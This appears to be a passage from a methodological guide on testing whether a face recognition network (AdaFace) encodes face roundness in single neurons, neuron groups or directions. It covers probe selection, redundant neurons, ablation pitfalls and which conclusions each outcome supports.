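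The researcher should compare directions in the template. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) converted templates between ten face recognition networks that differed in design, training data or loss. When set to accept 1% of different-person pairs, the networks on their own recognised an average of 96% of same-person pairs. When one template in each pair came from another network, they recognised 95% after a linear conversion and 91% after only a rotation. Separately trained networks therefore seem to store much the same information along different axes, as expected if the axes are arbitrary.

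A linear conversion, fitted on other faces, can map the first copy's roundness direction into the second copy's template. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the second copy's own roundness direction would be strong support, because random directions would produce a far lower similarity. The high recognition rates don't guarantee this result, because a conversion could lose roundness and still match most faces.

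### Why another search might find other neurons

Even within one copy of AdaFace, another search could return a different set of twelve neurons that works equally well. Neighbouring neurons in a channel process overlapping parts of the face, so they often respond almost identically. If each of the twelve had three perfect substitutes, there would be 4¹², or about 17 million, equally good groups.

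The selection method then determines which group of neurons the researcher finds. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and roundness is twice that activation. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all predict it perfectly. The absolute values of the weights sum to 2 in each case, so a probe that penalizes this sum may keep either neuron or both. The squares of the weights sum to 4, 4 and 2, so a probe that penalizes that sum keeps both.

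Cavus and colleagues measured this effect in a language model with 348,160 neurons, using three sets of questions. Of the 22 neurons their probes selected, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the group. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the average overlap between groups (neurons in both groups divided by neurons in at least one) was between 0.45 and 0.69. For comparison, two groups of twelve that share eight neurons have an overlap of 0.5. When they switched to the penalty on squares and kept the same number of top neurons, at most a quarter of the original group remained. The groups for biomedical questions and general web questions had no neurons in common, yet the probe for web questions detected false biomedical answers with an AUC of 0.81.

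It also isn't obvious which rule for choosing neurons is best. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) found that, for small groups of neurons, a linear probe was more accurate with another kind of probe's ranking than with its own. The researcher should therefore report the rule used to choose the neurons, when the search stopped, how much the group changed on resampled people, and which other neurons could replace each member.

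Ablating a neuron can also have no visible effect because another neuron does the same job, as in the earlier example of two neurons that both measured roundness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses a similar pair. Each neuron copies the input, and the output turns on if either neuron is on. Either neuron alone explains the network's normal behaviour, so preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help to choose between them. Switching neurons on is more informative, because forcing either one on while the input is off turns on the output, which shows that the network uses both. The equivalent test for roundness is to swap in activations from a round face, one neuron at a time.

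### What each result would justify

The middle layer and the template can have different outcomes, so each needs its own sentence.

| Outcome | Sentence it would justify |
|---|---|
| One neuron passes every test | "In this layer, one neuron predicts our roundness score about as well as the whole layer does, and changing it alters which faces match." |
| A small group passes every test | "These 12 neurons, chosen one by one, are enough to predict roundness about as well as the whole layer, and AdaFace uses them. Other groups may work equally well." |
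| Only a direction passes | "This layer encodes roundness along a direction spread over many neurons, and AdaFace uses it. We found no small group that does the same job." |
| Roundness is readable, but removing it changes no decisions | "Roundness can be predicted from this layer, but we found no evidence that AdaFace uses it to match faces." |
| Nothing passes | "We found no sign of roundness in this layer with linear methods, which would probably have detected any single neuron with a correlation of 0.18 or more." |

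The invented results justify the second sentence for the middle layer. They would support the third sentence for the template if a probe could read roundness from it and removing the direction changed decisions.

One failed ablation is not enough to support the fourth sentence. The researcher should also have removed the substitutes, or the whole direction, and tested pairs close enough to the match threshold for a small change to alter the result.

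The figure in the last sentence depends on the number of people. With 1,000 people and 50,176 neurons, a neuron with a true correlation of 0.18 has about an 80% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold. For the template, a correlation of 0.15 gives the same chance. Roundness spread thinly over hundreds of neurons could fall below both limits, so the researcher should also report the whole-layer probe's result before concluding that roundness is absent.
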